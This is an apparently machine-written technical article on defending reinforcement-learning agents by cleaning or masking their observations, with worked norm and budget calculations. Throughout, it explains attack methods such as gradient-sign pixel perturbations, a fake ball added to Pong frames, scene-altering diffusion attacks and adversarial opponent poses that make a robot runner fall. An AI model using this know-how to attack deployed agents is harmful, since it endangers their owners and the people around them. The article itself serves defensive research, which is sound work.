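# Cleaning an agent's observations without detecting attacks: input alteration defences in reinforcement learning

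## What it means to clean observations without looking for an attack

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by reward. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the outcome, and gradually learns to choose actions that score well. Such agents play video games, steer simulated cars and control robots. They choose actions based on sensor input, so an adversary who can alter that input can make a competent agent act badly without changing the agent or its environment.

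Input alteration defences use a cleaning function to try to remove an adversary's changes from the observation before the agent acts on it. Some first test whether an attack is under way, but the defences discussed here clean every observation without testing. This avoids the hard problem of telling tampered observations from unaltered ones, but the designer has to guess in advance what an attack would look like. The function will also process, and perhaps damage, many observations that nobody has tampered with.

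### An agent that plays from pixels

The standard example is the Atari player in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), a neural network trained to play Atari 2600 games from the screen image alone. The program converts each colour frame of 210×160 pixels to grey, shrinks it, and crops it to an 84×84 square that roughly covers the playing area. It then stacks the last four squares. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that frames are stacked because a single frame does not show velocity. For example, a still from Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is going.

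The stack is the agent's observation, a list of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 brightness values. The policy is the function that turns an observation into an action. In this agent, the policy is a network with 4 to 18 outputs, one for each joystick action available in the game. Each output estimates how much reward will follow from its action, and the agent takes the action with the largest estimate. The reward at each step is the change in the game score. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting slightly less.

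An observation can differ from the environment's actual state even when nobody interferes. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sensor too imprecise to register the state correctly. So it helps to have a separate term, the clean state, for what the agent would have observed with no adversary present. For the Atari player, the clean state is the untampered stack of four frames. Much of the literature calls the clean state the "true state".

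### Norms and budgets

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used this kind of input to attack Atari agents trained with three algorithms on four games. They measured the strength of an attack with a norm, a rule that reduces the changes to all 28,224 input numbers to a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the designer assumes the adversary can make, measured in a stated norm.

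The choice of norm determines what an attack looks like. If brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 lets the adversary change every pixel by up to a thousandth of the range. Saving the frame as an ordinary 8-bit image would erase the change, because the 256 grey levels are about 0.004 apart. Yet attacks with this budget cut the agent's return by half or more in many of the cases that Huang and colleagues tried.

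The fast gradient sign method shows why such small changes are enough. It approximates the network as linear near the current frame, with a weight w for each pixel. The adversary shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which moves the output by ε times the sum of all the |w|. Each shift has a tiny effect, but the effects add up because all 28,224 pixels move the output in the same direction.

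For the ℓ1 norm, Huang and colleagues set the budget at ε times the number of pixels, to match the total change the ℓ∞ adversary can make. With ε = 0.001, the budget is about 28, enough to turn about 28 pixels from black to white. In one Pong example, the best ℓ1 attack added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real one. At equal ε, these concentrated attacks did the most harm.

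How much an attack budget allows depends on the setting. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) applies ε to each coordinate of a robot's observation in raw units, so the same ε allows quite different attacks on different robots. A norm also doesn't measure whether an attack changes the meaning of an observation. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) show a simulated street scene after an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 15/255. The noise is plainly visible, but the pedestrians are all still where they were.

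### The defended chain

With a cleaning function in place, each decision runs through a fixed sequence:

clean state s → adversary's change → tampered observation s̃ → cleaning function g → policy π → action a

In symbols, a = π(g(s̃)). When nobody attacks, s̃ is just s, and the agent acts on g(s). The environment, meanwhile, carries on from its true state. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, draw the consequence that an adversary of this sort can do harm only by getting the agent to choose a poor action. (With stacked frames, though, tampering with a single incoming frame can spoil four decisions in a row.)

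Therefore, g does not have to restore the clean state pixel for pixel, as long as its output leads the policy to an equally good action. It must preserve the task-relevant signal, the part of the observation whose loss would change which action is best. In Pong, that signal includes a ball only a few pixels across, so a filter that removes the fake ball by deleting small bright blobs would also delete the real one.

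A cleaning function that works without a detector depends on an assumption about the attack. If the designer assumes an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, rounding every pixel to the nearest of 256 grey levels is a good defence, because it makes the tampered frames of Huang and colleagues identical to the originals. But an adversary with a budget of 0.01 breaks that assumption and can move a pixel by two and a half grey levels, which rounding will not undo.

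Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, built a defence of this kind for a simulated highway driver whose observation is a list of 25 numbers. They trained the policy on clean observations and froze it. At every step, their attack perturbs the observation by the fast gradient sign method, and three cleaning functions each process the perturbed observation separately. The first adds small random noise. The second is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrower layer and rebuilds it, trained on 5,000 clean observations. The third uses principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the few directions along which observations vary most. The policy acts on the average of the three outputs.

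The undefended driver earned a mean reward of 30.63 without an attack and 5.87 under attack. Each cleaning function alone barely helped, raising the reward to between 6.57 and 7.15, while averaging all three raised it to 18.38. In an easier merging task, averaging brought the reward back to 11.49, compared with 11.93 originally. Mohan and colleagues offer only a hypothesis for why averaging works better, which is that each function makes up for the others' failures.

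All of these rewards for the defended driver are attacked returns, meaning the total reward under a stated attack. Mohan and colleagues do not report a clean return, which is what the defended agent earns when nobody attacks it. Their figure of 30.63 is for the driver without any cleaning, so we cannot tell how much the three filters reduce the reward when there is no attack.

### What the survey literature records

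The term "input alteration", as used here, comes from *SoK*, a 2023 survey by Standen, Kim and Szabo that ACM Computing Surveys later published as *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They define it as mitigating an attack by removing the adversarial component of an observation or of a message between agents. They divide these defences by whether they need a detector, a component that decides whether an observation has been attacked. A defence with a detector can limit itself to blocking or repairing the inputs that the detector flags, while one without a detector has to alter observations based on assumptions about the adversary's capabilities, such as the size of the perturbation.

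From a final set of 57 papers they collected six input alteration defences:

| Defence | Needs a detector | Attack it counters | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation masking | No | Natural adversarial examples | Negative |
| Blinding | No | Natural adversarial examples | Not evaluated |
| DQWAE | No | Observation perturbation | Positive |
| Instance-based defence | Yes | Observation perturbation | Not evaluated |
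| Message filtering for robust cooperation | Yes | Malicious communications | Not evaluated |
| Message filter | Yes | Communication perturbation | Not evaluated |

Masking replaces part of the observation with an uninformative value, and DQWAE cleans the observation with an autoencoder. A natural adversarial example is a situation that an opponent creates through legal moves and that the victim's policy handles badly. Two of the three detector-free defences target these situations, which involve no tampering with pixels, so they address a different threat from the one Huang and colleagues studied.

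Standen and colleagues use this small table to state the central worry about cleaning in reinforcement learning, which is that methods without a detector risk removing valuable data from the input. They cite the masking result as their example and contrast it with the autoencoder result, where DQWAE improved on the original agent.

This evidence is weak in either direction. Only two of the six defences have a verdict on performance, each verdict is a single word, and the two come from different agents facing different attacks. Standen and colleagues also list DQWAE, the one success, among the adversarial training defences, so some of its benefit may come from how the agent was trained and not from the cleaning. The table does show that removing information can hurt performance but doesn't always.

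The same survey describes an ideal defence as one that would remove the adversarial aspects of an observation and keep everything important that the attack had not changed. It also recommends measuring how any new defence affects an agent that is not under attack. Four of the six rows have no such measurement.

### Training against attacks, and detecting them

Adversarial training changes the policy by training the agent on a mix of clean and attacked observations, so that it learns to act well on both. A cleaning function leaves the policy unchanged, so owners who lack the resources to retrain an agent can still use one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say adversarial training is resource-intensive because it needs many attacked samples and repeated robustness checks during learning. A stronger variant trains an attacker alongside the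 agent, which Venkatesh and colleagues describe as resource-intensive and sometimes unstable. Sun and colleagues add that such methods do not scale to image inputs. The protection can also be narrow, and Standen and colleagues report that it holds only against the particular attack used in training.

Defences that leave the observation unchanged can still lower the clean return. Venkatesh and colleagues tested an agent that tracks every position it might be in and picks the action with the best worst-case outcome. On a 5×5 grid with no attacker present, an ordinary agent averaged 7.35 and the cautious one averaged −687, mostly because it failed to finish before the step limit. When they used the cautious agent's learned values with an ordinary decision rule, the average rose to −15 and a typical run scored about 7, so most of the loss came from caution at decision time. They suspect that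 an adversary who can shift the apparent position by a whole cell is too strong for such a small map. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the cautious agent performed as well as the ordinary one.

Detection adds a judgement about whether something is wrong and leaves the policy and the observation unchanged. A PCA detector, for example, projects the observation onto the usual directions of variation, measures how much is left over, and raises an alarm if the remainder is large. Mohan and colleagues use the same projection to clean the observation, passing the result straight to the policy without a threshold or an alarm.

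Detectors make mistakes. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a detector for agents with a planted backdoor, had a false-positive rate of around 0.10 on two Atari games, or about one false alarm for every ten harmless cases. In *Know Your Enemy*, standard classifiers that had to recognise an adversarial opponent from a single time step reached at most about 71% accuracy. Detection also requires continuous monitoring, often on a machine that has very little time per decision. After an alarm, something still has to choose an action, and Standen and colleagues point to one detection method that has no way of removing or repairing the observations it flags.

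Cleaning needs no detection threshold and raises no false alarms, but its errors are spread over every step the agent takes, which makes them easier to overlook.

Recent authors differ on whether to treat this approach as its own class of defence. Demontis and colleagues, in 2021, listed sanitisation separately from detection and adversarial training. Wu and colleagues, reviewing work from 2021 to 2025, use five classes: adversarial training, competitive training (against an opponent that learns too), robust learning, detection, and distillation (passing a policy on to a second, less sensitive network). They have no separate class for input cleaning, and mention repairing the input only as a step after a detector raises an alarm.

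Sun and colleagues, writing within weeks of that survey, describe current defences very differently. They sort them into regularisation (training a policy to respond smoothly to small changes), adversarial training, and denoising with diffusion models (image generators that remove noise step by step). They count the diffusion defences among the most advanced, able to withstand the strongest attacks that stay within a norm bound. Their own attack ignores that bound and changes what the scene shows, for instance by erasing a pedestrian from a crossing, and it gets past those defences too.

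## Stating what the adversary can do

The pedestrian-erasing attack succeeds because the defences it beats assume small pixel changes. If the designer leaves such an assumption vague, nobody can tell afterwards whether the cleaning function failed or faced an attack it was not designed to handle. The designer's first task is therefore to state what the adversary can do, in units that others can check.

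### The state-adversarial MDP

The usual model of reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds an adversary and calls the result a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). The perturbation set B(s) contains every observation the adversary may show the agent when the true state is s. The adversary picks one, the agent acts on it, and the environment's next state depends on that action and s.

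Zhang and colleagues restrict the adversary to B(s) because the problem can become trivial if the adversary can show the agent anything. They say B(s) is usually a set of "neighbouring" states, close enough to s that the observation is still meaningful. In their experiments, it contains everything within ε of s in the ℓ∞ norm. They also assume the adversary follows a fixed rule, so the same clean state always produces the same false observation.

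A toy world from the same paper shows how much harm a large B(s) allows. It has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move on". The agent earns 1 for leaving S₁, and 1 for staying in S₂ or S₃. With γ = 0.99, the best policy earns 1 at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the adversary can show any state in place of any other, it can show S₂ when the agent is in S₁, and S₁ when the agent is in S₂ or S₃. An agent following the best policy then always picks the wrong action and earns nothing. An agent that ignores its observation and picks either action with equal probability still earns 50 on average. An agent that always stays earns 100 if it starts in S₂ or S₃ and 0 if it starts in S₁.

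No memoryless policy is best from every starting state in this world, and Zhang and colleagues prove that some SA-MDPs have no optimal memoryless policy. Adding a memoryless cleaning function g does not change this, because g followed by π is also a memoryless policy.

They also prove that the adversary can lower the return by at most a constant times the largest difference between the agent's action probabilities at s and at any observation in B(s). If cleaning leads the policy to the same action everywhere in B(s), the adversary cannot lower the return. But with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is about 19,800 and the return cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when the probabilities differ by less than about half a percentage point.

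*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a more general model in which the adversary can also change the true state, the action or the reward. Cleaning observations does not address those attacks. The paper shows that an adversary facing a fixed policy can compute its best attack efficiently. Computing even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard once the adversary can alter observations, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. Cleaning functions avoid solving that general problem, and each relies on a narrower assumption about B(s).

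### Magnitude, scope and tempo

Standen and colleagues split the assumption into parts. Their model covers several agents, each with its own observations and rewards, and describes the attack on each agent by three quantities:

- The magnitude Δ is the largest change to any single element of the observation.
- The scope Σ is the set of elements that the adversary changes in a given state.
- The tempo Θ determines whether the adversary attacks in a given state.

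For a single agent, Δ is the same as the ℓ∞ budget ε. A perturbation set B(s) could also encode scope and tempo, since it can differ from state to state, but a designer who writes only "ε = 1/255" has implicitly assumed that the adversary can change every pixel at every step. A patch attack, such as a printed square on an object in view, combines a small scope with a large magnitude. Standen and colleagues consider such attacks easier to carry out than other observation attacks, because the adversary needs to change only a small part of the scene.

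Timing matters to attackers because an attack does more damage at some moments than at others. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), an attacker on Pong used the agent's value estimates to choose when to perturb its observations, which was more efficient than perturbing every frame. A cleaning function that uses past observations needs an assumption about the attack's timing, but a memoryless one does not, because it treats every observation alike.

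If the agent receives stacked frames, the designer should also say whether the adversary alters each frame as it arrives or alters the finished stack, as in the attacks of Huang and colleagues. An adversary that alters the finished stack can show the agent a different version of the same frame at each decision.

The adversary's knowledge needs a separate entry. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, assume an adversary that knows both the environment and the policy. *Ignore the noise* (2018), which uses an autoencoder as its defence, assumes a black-box adversary that makes small changes without access to the agent's network. This adversary is weaker, but perhaps not by much. Huang and colleagues built attacks on one policy and used them against another. The attacks lost strength, especially when the two policies were trained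 with different algorithms, but in most cases the ℓ1 attacks did nearly as much damage as before.

Each family of cleaning function makes a different bet about the attack:

| Cleaning function | Assumption about the attack | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Where: the change lies inside the masked part | A change anywhere else |
| Rounding or added noise | How large: each change is small beside the rounding step or the noise | A few large changes |
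| Autoencoder | Resemblance: the change looks like the noise used in training | An unfamiliar kind of change |
| Diffusion model | Recoverability: the true scene is still the most plausible reading | A change to another plausible scene |
| Projection | Direction: the change lies outside the directions kept | A change along a kept direction |

Some defences draw on more than one row. *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers both autoencoder-style denoising and "bounded transformations", such as rounding, that aim to bring the clean and attacked inputs close together.

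Only the second row depends directly on a number. Sun and Zheng describe their diffusion defence as agnostic to ε, because they train the model on valid game states and use it to purify any incoming frame. The defence still relies on the assumption that the attack produces frames that could not occur in a real game.

### Converting between norms

A numerical limit on the adversary means little without its norm, its pixel scale and the number of inputs. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) gives the general form as ‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ ε, where x is the original input, x′ is the altered one and p names the norm. If the adversary changes each of d inputs by the same amount c, the change has size c in ℓ∞, c√d in ℓ2 and cd in ℓ1. The Atari player has d = 28,224 inputs, so the same change has size 168c in ℓ2 and 28,224c in ℓ1.

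A change of 1/255 on every pixel therefore has an ℓ2 size of 168/255, or about 0.66. *Deep Adversarial Reinforcement Learning With Noise Compensation by Autoencoder* (Ohashi, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2021) trained DQWAE with an ℓ2 budget of 0.05. Spread evenly, that is 0.05/168, or about 0.0003 per pixel. The budget is about a thirteenth of the ℓ2 size of the 1/255 change, even though 0.05 is a larger number than 1/255 (about 0.004).

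The average can also mislead. An ℓ2 adversary can use the whole 0.05 on one pixel, moving it by nearly 13 grey levels, which the 1/255 adversary cannot do. Neither budget contains the other. Rounding to 256 grey levels would erase a change of 0.0003 on every pixel. But with the same budget, the adversary can move almost 650 pixels just past the halfway point between levels, and rounding then turns each of those changes into a full grey level.

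Papers also define ε differently. Huang and colleagues multiply by √d in their ℓ2 attack, so their ε stays a per-pixel figure, and ε = 0.001 allows a total length of 0.168. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses ε for the total length itself, and shows a Pong frame attacked with ℓ∞ 0.03 beside one attacked with ℓ2 2.4. In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (2018), an ℓ2 constraint of 0.0001 makes the perturbation visible, though not enough to bother a human player. That figure must be on some other scale, because a total length of 0.0001 on pixels running from 0 to 1 could change any one pixel by at most a fortieth of a grey level.

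Huang and colleagues scale their pixels from 0 to 1, as do Zhang and colleagues. Ohashi and colleagues don't give a range. If their pixels run from 0 to 255, their budget is 255 times smaller relative to the range than calculated above. The table below converts these budgets, and the largest Pong budget in *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024), to the running example. It assumes pixels run from 0 to 1 and treats each ℓ2 figure as a total length.

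| Source | Budget as printed | Change per pixel, spread evenly | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | ℓ∞, 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 0.004 | 0.66 |
| *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* | ℓ∞, 10/255 | 0.04 | 6.6 |
| *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* | ℓ∞, 0.03 | 0.03 | 5.0 |
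| *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* | ℓ2, 2.4 | 0.014 | 2.4 |
| Ohashi and colleagues | ℓ2, 0.05 | 0.0003 | 0.05 |
| *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* | ℓ2, 0.0001 | 0.0000006 | 0.0001 |

The number of inputs matters as much as the scale. Spreading the ℓ2 budget of 2.4 evenly over one 84×84 frame instead of four gives 0.029 per pixel, almost the same as the ℓ∞ budget beside it.

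Two tests with the same norm, scale and ε may still not be comparable. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) notes that two well-known robust agents, SA-DQN and RADIAL, play in simpler Atari configurations than the traditional ones. Test settings vary even more outside Atari. For simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues use ℓ∞ budgets from 0.05 for a walking body to 1.5 for a reaching arm, measured on normalised observations.

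### Two states, one observation

Some attacks defeat every memoryless cleaning function. Suppose two clean states s₁ and s₂ need different actions and lie within 2ε of each other. Their midpoint, (s₁ + s₂)/2, is within ε of both, so the adversary can show the agent this midpoint in either state. The cleaning function then returns the same output in both states, and the policy picks the same action, which is wrong in at least one of them. Randomising does not help much. If the agent takes the action that suits s₁ with probability p, it errs with probability 1 − p in s₁ and p in s₂, so it errs at least half the time in one of the two states.

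The converse also holds if every state has a single best action. Any two clean states within ε of the same observation are within 2ε of each other. If no two states that close need different actions, all the clean states that could have produced the observation have the same best action, and a cleaning function could safely return any of them. (Finding one among images of 28,224 pixels is a separate difficulty.) For a perturbation set of another shape, the test is whether B(s₁) and B(s₂) overlap.

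Pong shows how much the choice of norm matters. Suppose the ball covers four pixels, each 0.5 brighter than the background, and two stacks differ only in where the ball is. Then 32 pixels differ, eight in each of the four frames. The midpoint between the stacks shows two balls, each 0.25 brighter than the background. To reach it from either stack, the adversary needs a budget of 0.25 in ℓ∞, 1.41 in ℓ2 or 8 in ℓ1. At ε = 0.001, the three adversaries of Huang and colleagues have budgets of 0.001, 0.168 and 28 in these norms, so only the ℓ1 adversary can hide which of the two positions the ball is in.

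When a small ℓ∞ attack ruins a Pong agent, the tampered frames probably still contain the information the agent needs, so a cleaning function has something to recover. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) reports that an ordinary agent scored −21, the worst possible result, under ℓ∞ attacks of 1/255. Under the same attacks, SA-DQN, which Zhang and colleagues trained to keep its preferred action the same throughout B(s), scored a perfect 21.

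### When history helps

An agent that remembers its past observations and actions can sometimes tell apart states that it couldn't distinguish from a single observation. Sun and Zheng do this with a belief, the set of clean states consistent with that history. After each action, the agent works out which states it could have reached from the current set and keeps only those within ε of the new observation.

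Suppose a robot moves one cell to the right at each step along a corridor, and the adversary can misreport its position by at most one cell. If the first report is cell 5, the robot is in cell 4, 5 or 6, and after one move it is in 5, 6 or 7. If the next report is 7, the robot must now be in 6, 7 or 8. Only 6 and 7 are consistent with both reports.

A more careful adversary would report 5, 6, 7, 8 and so on. Those reports fit a robot that started in cell 4 just as well as one that started in cell 6. The two possible positions are 2ε apart at every step, and the agent can't tell which is correct however many past reports it remembers.

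In general, the observation history doesn't help the agent when two runs of clean states, under the same actions, stay within 2ε of each other until they require different actions. It helps when the runs move further apart before then. For example, two balls that start at the same position with different speeds soon move too far apart for one false position to be within ε of both.

The method also requires a model of how the environment changes. With an exact model, the belief always contains the true state. For large state spaces, Sun and Zheng instead train a recurrent network to predict a few candidate states, but the true state may not be among them. Even exact tracking may leave much uncertainty about the state. In Venkatesh and colleagues' small grid world, the belief rarely narrowed to a single state. Sun and Zheng left open whether a strong attacker could exploit or manipulate the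 belief. Venkatesh and colleagues have since tested attackers that can observe the belief.

### Guessing the budget wrong

Both groups assume that the agent knows ε, or at least an estimate or upper bound. Suppose the corridor robot assumes a budget of one cell, but the adversary can shift the reported position by two. The robot starts in cell 4, the adversary reports 6, and the robot concludes that it is in 5, 6 or 7, which already excludes the true cell. After one move the robot is in cell 5, the adversary reports 7, and the belief becomes 6, 7 or 8. The adversary can continue like this indefinitely, and because the belief never becomes empty, the robot has no sign that its assumption is wrong.

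Robustly trained policies, which have no cleaning function, can also lose their protection abruptly as the attack budget grows. In the Pong results of *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, one version of SA-DQN fell from 21 at 1/255 to −19.4 at 3/255. Another version, trained with a different approximation of the worst case, held 21 at 3/255 and fell to −19.6 at 5/255. These scores were measured under projected gradient descent, an attack that repeats the fast gradient step and pulls the result back inside the budget. Scores also depend on the attack used. At 5/255, RADIAL still scored 21 against projected gradient descent but only 4.9 against the MinBest attack.

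If the assumed budget is too large, the candidates include the true state but also many others. On a square grid, a single reported position could come from 9 true positions if the budget is one cell in each direction, and from 49 if it is three. The more states the agent has to treat alike, the more likely some of them need different actions. An agent that prepares for the worst of them may do badly when nobody is attacking, as the cautious agent of Venkatesh and colleagues did on their grid.

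If a cleaning function is designed for a stronger adversary than the agent faces, it removes distinctions the policy needs. In the extreme case, it returns the same output for every observation, so no attack can change the output, but the policy gets no information from it. The coin-tossing agent in Zhang and colleagues' toy world is in that position. It earns 50 with or without an adversary, while an agent that could trust its observations would earn 100.

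## Masking part of the observation

Masking discards part of the observation and passes the rest to the policy unchanged. If the observation is (u, v), where v holds the inputs the adversary can change, the mask replaces v with a fixed value c, so g(u, v) = (u, c). No change to v reaches the policy, however large. The designer doesn't need a perturbation budget, but does need a correct list of the inputs in v. However, the policy can no longer distinguish two clean states that differ only in v, even if they need different actions.

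### Building the mask

The designer has to decide which inputs to hide, what to replace them with, when to hide them, and whether to retrain the policy.

Finding the inputs that the adversary controls is hard. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested a mask on simulated robots that compete in pairs. Each robot observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints. An adversary who controls the opponent sets the opponent's joint positions directly, so those belong in v. But the adversary can also make the opponent bump into the robot, which changes the robot's own joint and contact readings. Masking those readings is impractical because the robot needs them to keep its balance.

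The fill value c should give the policy as little information as possible. Zero is often a poor choice, because a joint coordinate of zero still specifies a position, perhaps an unusual one. Gleave and colleagues used a typical starting position for the opponent, which the network had seen at the start of its training games. This value is still inaccurate, since it makes the opponent appear to stay at its starting position for the whole game.

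Permanently masking part of the observation protects against attacks on that part whenever they occur, but the agent never gets the information it contains. Masking it only at chosen moments keeps more information but requires the designer to predict when the attack will matter.

A policy trained on full observations has learned to rely on v, and the mask replaces the true value of v with a wrong one. Retraining the policy with the mask in place lets it learn to act without v, if the owner has the resources to retrain it.

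### A runner that does better blind

In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner wins by reaching a finish line and a blocker wins by preventing it. Gleave and colleagues took a runner that had trained for hundreds of millions of time steps by self-play, against old versions of its opponent. They froze its policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's training. This adversary controlled only its own body in the arena and could not edit the runner's observations or inspect its network.

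The adversary learned to drop to the ground and lie in contorted positions instead of blocking, and the runner falls over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues fixed the runner's reading of its opponent's position at a typical starting value to check that the adversary was winning by influencing what the runner saw. They played 1,000 games for each pairing. The adversary beat the normal runner in 86% of games, but the masked runner won 99% of its games against the same adversary. The mask hurt the runner against a normal blocker, which won 47% of games against the normal runner and 78% against the masked one.

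These results form a cycle. The adversary beats the normal runner, the normal runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker beats the masked runner, and the masked runner beats the adversary. Gleave and colleagues report a similar trend in their other games, and they warn against training methods such as self-play that assume players can be ranked from worst to best.

They used the mask as a diagnostic and proposed further training as the defence. They did not retrain the runner to play without seeing its opponent, so the 31-point loss against a normal blocker may overstate how much masking must reduce performance. They also did not retrain the adversary against the masked runner. The 99% therefore measures success against an attack that depends entirely on the inputs the mask removes, and a blocker trained against the masked runner would probably do better. Standen and colleagues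 are referring to losses like the 31-point one when they list observation masking as having a negative effect on performance.

### Why information can hurt

The result looks paradoxical because an ideal decision-maker never does worse, on average, by looking before it acts. I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

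Suppose a blocker will dive left or right with equal probability. The runner gets past by going the other way, and scores 1 if it does. If the runner chooses without looking, its expected score is 0.5 whichever direction it picks. If it looks first, it always gets past and scores 1.

In general, let Pr(k) be the probability that looking gives result k, and let U(a | k) be the expected value of action a given that result. The two options are worth:

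- choosing without looking: maxₐ Σₖ Pr(k) U(a | k)
- looking first: Σₖ Pr(k) maxₐ U(a | k)

An agent that looks first can pick the best action for each result. It could also pick the same action every time, which would give it the value of not looking, so the value of looking is never lower than the value of not looking. The two are equal only when a single action is best whatever the agent sees. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves the same inequality for sequences of decisions, provided the agent knows the optimal value of each action.

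Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, states the proof's assumptions. Observing something must not change it. Lighting a match to check that it is dry, for example, violates this assumption. The agent must also update its beliefs correctly on what it observes and then choose the action with the highest expected value.

The runner does not meet these last two conditions. Its policy is a fixed network, trained in games against opponents that tried to win in ordinary ways. A blocker lying on the ground should make the runner's task easier, but the network responds to the sight with movements that make the runner fall. The network also cannot ignore the input. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) studies a cautious agent that judges each option by its worst expected value over a set of possible probabilities. It shows that free information can hurt such an agent only if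 the agent has to act on the signal. The mask makes the runner ignore its opponent, even when seeing it would have been useful.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that Good's theorem can also fail when actions change the probabilities of the states. This can happen in games when an opponent plans around what the agent will see and do. It can't explain the gap between 14% and 99%, because the same adversary, with the same fixed policy, played against both runners.

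Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the runner's collapse either. Gleave and colleagues also tried a blocker that moved at random and one that exerted no control over its body, and each won less than 1% of games. The adversary had found particular poses that disrupt the runner's network. But in their penalty-shootout game, the random and lifeless opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games. A designer masking that agent's observations would need to choose the fill value more carefully, since some policies handle odd inputs badly even when nobody has optimised those inputs to disrupt them.

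Gleave and colleagues suspected that an agent is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of the agent's inputs. They compared two versions of a sumo game. The opponent's joint positions make up 15 of the victim's inputs when the players have four-legged "ant" bodies, and 24 when they have humanoid bodies. The adversary won far less often in the ant version. In the humanoid version, one of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the adversary, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two, less often than normal opponents did.

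This fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it. The two bodies differ in much more than the number of joints, and a four-legged robot is presumably harder to topple than a two-legged one. A better test would keep the humanoid body and mask the opponent's joints a few at a time. A designer could also learn from it whether hiding part of v is enough.

### How common the adversary has to be

Whether the runner should wear the mask depends on whom it expects to meet. Every game of You Shall Not Pass has a winner, so the figures above convert directly into the runner's win rates:

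| Runner | Against a normal blocker | Against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53% | 14% |
| Masked | 22% | 99% |
| Effect of the mask | −31 points | +85 points |

Suppose a share q of opponents are this adversary and the rest are normal blockers. Masking raises the overall win rate when 85q > 31(1 − q), or when q exceeds 31/116, about 27%. At that threshold, the masked and unmasked runners both win about 43% of their games. With 1,000 games per pairing, sampling error could move the threshold by two or three percentage points.

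The calculation treats all losses alike. If a loss to the adversary does ten times the damage of an ordinary loss, the threshold drops to 31/881, about 3.5%.

It also assumes that the adversary keeps lying on the ground. An attacker who knew about the mask could play like the normal blocker, against which the masked runner wins 22% of the time. That is only 8 points above the normal runner's win rate against the original adversary, so the threshold would rise to 31/39, or about 79%.

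A runner could instead choose at random, before each game, whether to mask part of its observation. On these figures, masking in about a third of games would give it a win rate of about 43% against either opponent. That is much better than the worst case for a runner that always masks (22%) or never does (14%), although an adversary trained against the mixture might push the win rate below 43%.

An owner who can retrain the agent has an option that sacrifices less performance against normal opponents. Gleave and colleagues continued training the runner against a random mix of the adversary and the normal blocker. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%, while the normal blocker's rose only from 48% to 57%. (These starting figures differ by a point from those given earlier because the paper prints both.) Since the drop is about 77 points and the rise is 9, retraining lowers the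 average win rate of the runner's opponents once more than roughly 10% of them are the adversary.

But a new adversary that Gleave and colleagues trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the original had, by lying where the runner would trip over it. Masking the opponent's position offers no obvious protection against this method, because the runner can still trip over an opponent it can't see.

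### Blinding at chosen moments

With a permanent mask, the runner does 31 points worse against normal blockers because the mask hides useful information throughout the game. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tried hiding the opponent only at the time steps that seemed to decide the result.

They find those steps with a second model, which learns to predict a game's outcome from a recording of it. For You Shall Not Pass, they used 31,900 recorded games, each padded to 200 time steps. Every step contains 380 observed numbers and the 17 numbers that make up the runner's action.

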